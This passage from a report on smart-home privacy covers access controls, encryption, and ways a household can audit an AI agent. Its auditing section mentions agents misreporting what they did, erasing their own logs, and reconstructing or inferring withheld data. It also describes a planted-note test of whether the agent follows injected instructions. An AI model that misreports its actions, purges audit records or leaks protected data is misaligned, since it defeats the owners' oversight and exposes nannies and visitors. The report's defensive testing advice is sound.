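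The check takes very little computing. The difficulty is applying it on every server, since one server without it leaves the whole system open, as DJI's incomplete first patch did. A company can test for the fault by creating two accounts, each with its own vacuum, and trying to reach the second vacuum with the first account's token. It would need to repeat this on every server and after every update. The test wouldn't have helped at Ring, where the servers worked as the company intended.

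### Staff access by case

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) is a fairly detailed model for controlling access by employees and contractors. Ring must limit each person's access to what their job requires, review that access at least once a year, and log each time someone opens a customer's recording. Staff may view a private recording only for listed reasons, such as a court order, an investigation of illegal activity, or a user's explicit consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

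A company could go further and tie access to a single case:

1. A customer reports that the doorbell keeps missing parcels.
2. The support agent asks for one clip that shows the problem, and the customer approves it.
3. The system opens that clip to that agent, and to nobody else.
4. The access ends when the agent closes the case.

Under these rules, the engineer who watched 81 women would have had to invent a case for each of them. The rules make support slower, because the agent has to ask again if the first clip doesn't show the fault. Engineers also can't browse recordings for unusual errors. And a company can restrict access only to recordings it can find. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their sensitive data was.

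The order has a gap for bystanders because it requires consent only from the account holder or someone they have authorised to use the account. If the owner agrees to let Ring's staff watch a clip of the nanny, Ring doesn't need to ask her.

The order against Ring has unusually strong rules on training. Ring had 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that staff had annotated for research. It had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed from them, unless it swore that this was technically infeasible. A company that risks losing a model has more reason to check where its recordings came from than one that risks only a fine.

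### Why end-to-end encryption conflicts with AI on a server

Ordinary encryption protects a video in transit and in storage, but the company holds the keys, so its staff or software can still decrypt it. With end-to-end encryption, only the owner's devices hold the keys. The camera encrypts the video, the company stores a file it can't read, and the owner's phone decrypts it. This would have prevented Ring employees from watching customers' videos, and a stranger with access to DJI's server would have received only scrambled pictures.

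However, an AI model needs unencrypted images. To write "person leaving package on porch", software on the company's servers needs the key to decrypt the clip, and once the servers have that key, the encryption is no longer end-to-end.

Ring leaves owners to choose between face recognition and end-to-end encryption, which can't be used together. According to Ring, face recognition also doesn't work with Ring Edge, an option for keeping video at home. The feature requires a paid plan or a trial, so Ring has a commercial reason to prefer that owners choose it over encryption.

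The FTC's order gives Ring a small incentive to encrypt recordings so that its staff can't decrypt them, because Ring doesn't have to log or restrict staff access to recordings that those staff can't decrypt.

End-to-end encryption has other drawbacks for owners. Someone who loses every device that holds the keys can lose the recordings too. If investigators recovered encrypted video from a company's systems, as the FBI recovered video in the Guthrie case, they would still need a key to watch it. The encryption also doesn't protect a picture that the owner sends to an AI service, which is roughly how footage from Meta's glasses reached its reviewers.

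### Processing that stays in the home

Running the model where the keys already are, on the camera, a phone or a hub in the home, resolves the conflict. The household's "parcel present" filter does this. DJI is moving in the same direction. Its *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* advertises end-to-end encryption for the Romo vacuum and a Local Data Mode that would upload no video or maps, though the page still marks the mode as "coming soon".

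Home hardware costs money, and the models it runs may be less accurate than those on a company's servers. If the only recorder is in the house, a burglar can also take it. The company gets no pictures from customers to train on, so it may need volunteers, as iRobot did, and has to protect them and their visitors better than iRobot did.

| Remedy | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed | Main cost |
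|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership check on every request | The Romo access | Ring's staff, who had permission | Testing every server after every change |
| Staff access by case | Most of the spying at Ring | Leaks by people whose job is to label the pictures | Slower support and repairs |
| End-to-end encryption | Spying at Ring, video from the Romo | Pictures that users or testers send for processing | No AI on the company's servers |
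| Local processing | All four, if no pictures left the device | Anyone with access to the device itself | Hardware, and possibly weaker models |

Local processing is the best choice for a doorbell that only reports parcels, because the household gives up little. If a camera has to upload video, it makes sense to choose end-to-end encryption over the written descriptions.

### Robots with a human operator

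Some home robots need human help. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reported in February 2026 that 1X was already selling a humanoid robot that the company claims can clean dishes and crack walnuts, often with some human help. If the helper steers the robot remotely, they have to see the room through its cameras, so neither encryption nor local processing can stop that stranger from seeing inside the home.

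DJI's promise for the Romo in 2026 is that remote viewing requires the owner's explicit consent. That is a reasonable minimum for a vacuum, but it's not enough for a robot with an operator, because the owner may be at work while the operator looks at the nanny. Before buying such a robot, an owner could ask its maker for firmer promises:

- The owner approves each session for one task, and the operator's access ends with it.
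- A light on the robot shows everyone in the room that a person is watching.
- Anyone in the room can end the session.
- Software blurs people before the operator sees the picture, and blocks the bedrooms and bathroom.
- The company doesn't train on the session unless everyone in view has agreed.

Blurring might not hinder the operator much when loading a dishwasher, since that requires seeing the plates but not the grandparent's face. It would be less suitable when the robot hands someone a cup. The makers will probably object most to the promise about training, because a recording of a person doing a chore through the robot is a good example for teaching it to do the chore alone.

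The invented household could schedule these sessions for hours when the child is at school and the nanny isn't working. The grandparent is usually at home, so the adults would need to ask them each time.

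## Checking what an agent could access and what it did

The two adults in the invented household need to know both what their agent could access and what it accessed, because the settings alone don't show whether it behaves as they intended. One agent may have access to the living-room camera for a year and never open it, while another with access only to the doorbell may open it fifty times a day. An audit log, which records the agent's permissions, requests and actions, should cover both access and use. If the log is missing or incomplete, the household has to look for other evidence.

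### Comparing grants with use

The easiest check is to list everything the agent is allowed to do and mark what it has done. This takes an evening and no equipment. In Home Assistant, the owner has to check every web address an AI app uses, since each can offer different tools. Home Assistant's snapshot covers only the exposed entities. If the broader set of tools is also on, the agent can read every log in the house even when the snapshot shows only three harmless signals.

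Suppose that, before settling on the narrow grant, the adults had let the agent use almost everything for a month. Counting each thing it may do with a device as one operation, they granted 42 operations, and the agent used 9:

| Device and operations | Granted | Used | Withdrawn if unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, child's code and fall alarm: read each | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Six lamps: on, off | 12 | 4 | 0 |
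| Doorbell camera: current picture, old clips, descriptions, switch on | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Living-room camera: the same four | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lock: state, history, lock, unlock, change codes | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Kitchen speaker: music, volume, announcements, past questions | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Vacuum: start, return, map, camera | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Three motion and door sensors: reading, history | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 9 | 23 |

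The adults should withdraw 23 of the 33 operations the agent didn't use. Nobody missed those 23 all month, and they would expose someone or open the door if the agent misread a request. They include the vacuum, which already runs on a schedule and could film the nanny if the agent started it at the wrong time. The agent can keep the other ten. It had no reason to read the fall alarm because nobody fell, and a mistake with the eight lamp operations or the music would do little harm.

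That leaves 19 operations, including the 9 the agent used, though it may not have needed all 9. If the agent opened the doorbell picture 14 times, and "parcel present" was working on 12 of those occasions, the adults can also withdraw access to the picture, leaving 18 operations.

A month is too short to reveal every need, such as watching the doorstep during a holiday. An adult can restore an operation for a few days when it is needed. The comparison also doesn't cover access by other routes, such as a browser where the owner is logged in.

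### What a log entry should contain

Counting uses requires a log, and ordinary device histories are a poor substitute. A history may record that the hall light came on but not who asked for it. Viewing a camera's feed doesn't change the device's state, so the history may not record it.

For one question about a parcel, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 14:10:07, entry 212 |
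| Request | "Has the parcel come?", from one adult's phone |
| Tool call | Take a picture |
| Arguments | Doorbell camera, now, one picture |
| Decision and reason | Allowed, because the parcel sensor had failed |
| Approval | None needed |
| Data returned | One picture, kept elsewhere for 15 minutes |

The log should also include refused calls. The adults would want to know if an agent kept trying to open the living-room camera, even if it never succeeded.

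Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that the software around the model should write the log entries, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also want each approval to include a count of how often the agent has used it. When an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, it can use one approval several times, so it might unlock a door twice when an adult agreed to unlock it once.

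A complete list of tool calls may not show what caused an agent's mistake. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step tasks and planted a fault in half of them. In some of these, the agent lost one of the user's restrictions while shortening a long conversation. In others, it saved a claim to memory without the limits on how the claim could be used. Logs of only tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, while logs that also tracked information entering and leaving the agent's memory revealed 98.3%. Neither kind of log flagged a run without a planted fault.

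The researchers chose faults that mostly happen between tool calls, so a plain log should be better at revealing simpler misuse, such as opening the wrong camera. But lost restrictions are a realistic problem. In a benchmark they cite, methods for shortening conversations kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If the adults tell the agent in a chat never to mention the nanny's movements, the log should record whether that rule was still in the conversation when the agent answered.

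### How chained hashes reveal tampering

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from some data. Changing even one letter of the data gives a completely different string. In a chained log, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Suppose someone changes the third of five log entries from "searched last week's clips" to "checked the hall light". The third hash no longer matches, and neither do the fourth and fifth, which depend on it.

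Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate all three hashes to hide the change. They can also delete entries from the end, and the shorter chain will show no error. A copy of the latest hash, kept where they can't reach it, makes both kinds of tampering detectable. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the log. In a home, that operator is usually the owner, so the other adult could receive the latest hash on their own phone each evening.

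Chaining takes very little storage or time. Entries in the experiment averaged 524 bytes, so a household that logged 100 a day would store about 19 MB a year. Most types of entry took less than 25 millionths of a second to write.

The agent also must not be able to change the log. One of Home Assistant's actions purges recorded history, so an agent with the broader set of tools could erase evidence of its own mistakes, perhaps while freeing space on a full disk at the owner's request.

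### What hubs and assistants record

Home Assistant's instructions for connecting AI apps don't mention a list of the calls an app has made. The owner can see when a token was last used and read the ordinary device history, but would probably need extra software to get an entry like the one above.

Voice assistants have long kept a history of what people say to them, but with gaps. In 2020, Dubois and colleagues found that Amazon and Google let users see their recordings, while Apple's HomePod and Harman Kardon's Invoke, which ran Microsoft's assistant, did not. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* reports that some companies' histories left out times when a smart speaker reacted to a false wake word that the company's servers then rejected. These findings are six years old, but they are a reason to check a company's history against a record the company didn't produce.

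### The log as a surveillance record

A detailed log can undo much of what the household has done to protect privacy. If it stores every picture, question and answer, it remains a searchable record of the nanny's week even after the clips have expired.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping sensitive text in a separate, encrypted store and putting only a hash of it in the log. For identifiers they recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. A house has so few possible identifiers that, without a key, anybody could hash the names of all the residents and see which one matched.

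This arrangement also allows deletion. If a courier asks the household to erase a description, the adults can delete the text from the separate store without breaking the chain, because the log holds only the hash. However, they can then no longer check what the agent told somebody about the courier.

A household that reviews the log monthly could keep entries for five weeks and delete the underlying text after a few days. Both adults should be able to read the log, and it should record each time one of them reads it.

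### Staging events and asking forbidden questions

Logs can be wrong, so the household can also test the agent with staged events. An adult can put an empty box on the step and see whether the agent reports a parcel, or hold up a note telling it to switch on a lamp and see whether it obeys. The child can enter their code at seven in the evening, when the agent should no longer receive that signal.

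One successful test proves little, because the same input can produce different results. When Dubois and colleagues replayed audio that had set off a speaker by mistake, most of it did so again in fewer than a quarter of the runs. If the agent passes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 successes, p is about 9.5%. That is tolerable for a parcel alert, but far too high for a door lock.

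The adults can also ask the agent for something it shouldn't be able to know. Asking "When did the nanny arrive?" is a weak test because the agent might guess the right time from the child's code, or decline to answer even though it has access to the camera. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested access controls for office agents by putting a program between the agents and their data to remove protected values. Over 3,621 trials, the rate of forbidden exposures and actions fell from 57.6% to 0.2% in their main comparison. Yet four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received and must have reconstructed.

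To test whether the agent can see through the living-room camera, an adult can write six random digits on a card, hold it in front of the camera and ask the agent to read them. The chance of guessing correctly is one in a million, so a right answer shows that the agent can see the picture or something derived from it. A wrong answer is less informative, and the adult should check the log for an attempted call to the camera. The agent also shouldn't reveal how many records it is withholding. In one trial, an agent used the number of filtered records to work out hidden information. If the household's agent says it has three clips it isn't allowed to show, it has revealed that something happened three times.

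### Whether mute means mute

A microphone test needs a comparison, because a speaker exchanges data with its maker even when nobody is talking. *Deep Adversarial Learning on Google Home devices* (2021) used nine days of traffic recorded with the microphone off, on in a quiet room, and on with background noise. A household can do a smaller version with a radio. If a muted speaker sends no more data with the radio playing than in silence, it probably isn't streaming the sound.

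*PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) notes that someone who compromises a speaker's software can use the speaker to listen in, so a software mute setting needs testing more than a switch that cuts the power. Unplugging the speaker is cruder but much easier to verify, provided the speaker has no battery.

Office staff have more reason to test the mute button in their meeting software. According to the UW–Madison College of Engineering, researchers found that most video-conferencing apps kept their access to the microphone when a user muted it. In *Are You Really Muted?*, Yang, West and colleagues (2022) found that one app sent statistics about the sound to its servers while muted. Using only those statistics, their software could distinguish six background activities, including cooking, cleaning and typing, with 81.9% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The app wasn't sending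 speech, but an employee who muted the call to wash up might still object to it sending this data.

### What network traffic reveals

For more detail, someone can record the traffic that passes through the home's router. Encryption hides the content, but the recording still shows which servers a device contacts, when, and how much it sends.

Dubois and colleagues used this method to check their smart speakers' lights and online histories. They left each speaker idle for a week and noted the highest peak in the data it sent. Then they asked it a short question, such as the capital of Italy, at least 135 times and noted the lowest peak that followed a question. They set the threshold halfway between these two peaks and counted any higher peak as a sign that the speaker was sending audio.

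| Speaker | Idle peak, B (KB/s) | Lowest question peak, A (KB/s) | Threshold (KB/s) | Accidental activations found by both light and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 | 100% |
| Amazon Echo Dot | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 94.6% or 97.6%, by generation |
| Harman Kardon Invoke | 9.7 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 81.0% |
| Apple HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 | Almost none |

The method failed on the HomePod because the speaker sometimes sent far more data when idle than after a question. On the other speakers, its results mostly matched the lights, and Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of constant recording. Four accidental activations lit up a speaker but did not appear in its online history, and the researchers found signs of transmission for three of them. Either the history had gaps or the company had received audio without storing it. Four cases are few, and the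 researchers didn't consider secret recording a significant risk.

A threshold like this can detect a live audio stream, but it would miss a transcript. The television dialogue in the study averaged 131 words a minute, or less than 1 KB of text. A device that transcribed speech itself could send a minute of conversation and stay far below the Echo's threshold of 12.2 KB in one second. It could also save audio and upload it at night with an update.

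Alexa devices now send every voice command to the cloud, so a burst of traffic is worth investigating only if it doesn't follow a real command.

Researchers can read what a device sends only if they capture the data before the device encrypts it. In *Your Echos are Heard* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022), the researchers could use a router to identify the servers an Echo contacted but couldn't decrypt what it sent, so they ran Amazon's Alexa software on their own small computer and recorded its data unencrypted. This works only if the manufacturer offers such software, and the copy may not behave exactly like the product people buy.

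Outsiders can learn from traffic too. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten AI models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. They found that the size and timing of the data could expose which model someone was using and what kind of task it was doing. An owner who records traffic should therefore record only the device being tested, since a recording of the whole network would include the nanny's phone, and should delete the file afterwards.

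Home network traffic doesn't show what happens on the company's servers. A DJI Romo's traffic would have looked normal while a stranger read the vacuum's data through those servers.

### Asking the company for its records

The owner can ask the company for a copy of everything it holds about them. Google and Amazon let account holders request a download. Where the GDPR applies, people without an account can ask too, and a company that controls their data also has to say why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it.

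A data request is a better check if someone stages an event first. An adult could say a nonsense sentence near the kitchen speaker, without the wake word, and look for it in the downloaded data a few weeks later. If the sentence is there, the speaker recorded it. Its absence is weaker evidence that the speaker didn't, because the company may have deleted the recording, unlinked it from the account or left it out of the download.

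In Europe, a data access request can also reveal whether staff viewed a recording. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, that a customer could learn when and why employees had consulted his data, though usually not which employees. By the same reasoning, a European camera owner could ask when a company's staff had opened a clip. The accuracy of the answer depends on the company's own log, and Ring, for example, had no basic system for detecting misuse before 2019.

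### Security labels and outside assessors

Households can't test for some faults, so they have to rely on specialists. A buyer should find out what the assessor examined before trusting a certificate. A test of a camera and its app doesn't cover the company's servers, its staff or the access that an owner later gives an agent.

The United States has been preparing a label for connected devices, the Cyber Trust Mark, but shoppers still could not use it in December 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the voluntary programme in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (FCC, 2024). Qualifying products would carry the mark and a QR code linking to a public registry. In April 2026, the FCC selected the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026), and in August it conditionally approved two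 more organisations to administer labels (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026).

The FCC was still asking for comments on the Cyber Trust Mark label's design, the registry and checks on products already on sale, according to Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*. The FCC proposes that makers renew their certification every three years, and is considering more frequent checks for home cameras, baby monitors and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Comments close on 23 December. An FCC commissioner hopes labelled products will reach shops within a year, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*.

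Three years is a long time for a device that gets new AI features through updates. A camera could receive the label one year and then get an update the next year that lets it describe and search its recordings.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory. As adopted in 2024, it has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The main requirements, such as secure default settings and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of security cameras, baby monitors and smart locks also need an outside assessor unless they follow approved standards. A camera put on the market before the 2027 date generally has to meet the main requirements only if the maker substantially changes it, so a buyer this winter can't count on them.

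Both schemes concern security against attackers. A doorbell that makes a faceprint of every courier could still qualify, because the owner and the company intended the faceprinting.

### What a bystander can check

Most of these methods depend on an account, a router or a receipt, which bystanders don't have:

| Method | Nanny | Courier or passer-by |
|---|---|---|
| List of grants | If the parents show her | No |
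| Agent's log | If the parents share it | No |
| Staged test | A few, such as watching a speaker's light | Hardly |
| Traffic capture | Not without access to the router | No |
| Data request | In Europe, to the company and perhaps the parents | In Europe, if they know whom to ask |
| Security label | If she can see it on the device | Only if it is visible from outside |

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each consequential action of an agent to a person, and contest it afterwards. Few of the systems they reviewed reliably allow both while keeping the agent within the authority someone delegated to it. Under their scheme, an agent should also answer to the people whose data it uses, but a nanny can't contest what an agent did if only the owner can open the log.

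Passers-by have a harder problem, because they may not know which company to ask. The plaintiffs in the Nest case say they can't identify which cameras scanned them. It would help if companies recorded when each camera had face recognition on, and if anyone had the right to query that record by place and time. A courier could give an address and the hour of a delivery, and the company could answer without searching for the courier's face. If face recognition was on, the courier could then ask the company to delete any faceprint from that visit.

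Such a right would need limits, since a stalker could use it to learn about someone's home. The company could at first disclose only whether the feature was on, and ask for evidence of the visit, such as a delivery record, before releasing more or deleting anything. This would work for a plaintiff who visited a few homes, but a person who walked down a street would have to ask about every door. A light or sign that shows when face recognition is on would help that person more.

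Courts can also order companies to search their records, but in the United States plaintiffs usually can't get such an order until their case survives a motion to dismiss, and they may need the records to survive it. A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to keep a record of scans and presuming that a scan took place if they can't produce it. Companies would object that this makes them pay for scans that never happened, but they could avoid the presumption by keeping a list of dates and settings that contains no faces.

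The parents in the invented household can do more for the nanny without waiting for a new law. They could give her a monthly extract from the log, listing every call that opened an indoor camera or searched old clips, with the time and the reason. They could also send the log's latest hash to her phone each evening. She couldn't learn anything about the family from the hash, but she could use it to prove that the parents had rewritten the log if they later did so. The log would still omit searches made in the doorbell's own app, because they don't pass through the agent.
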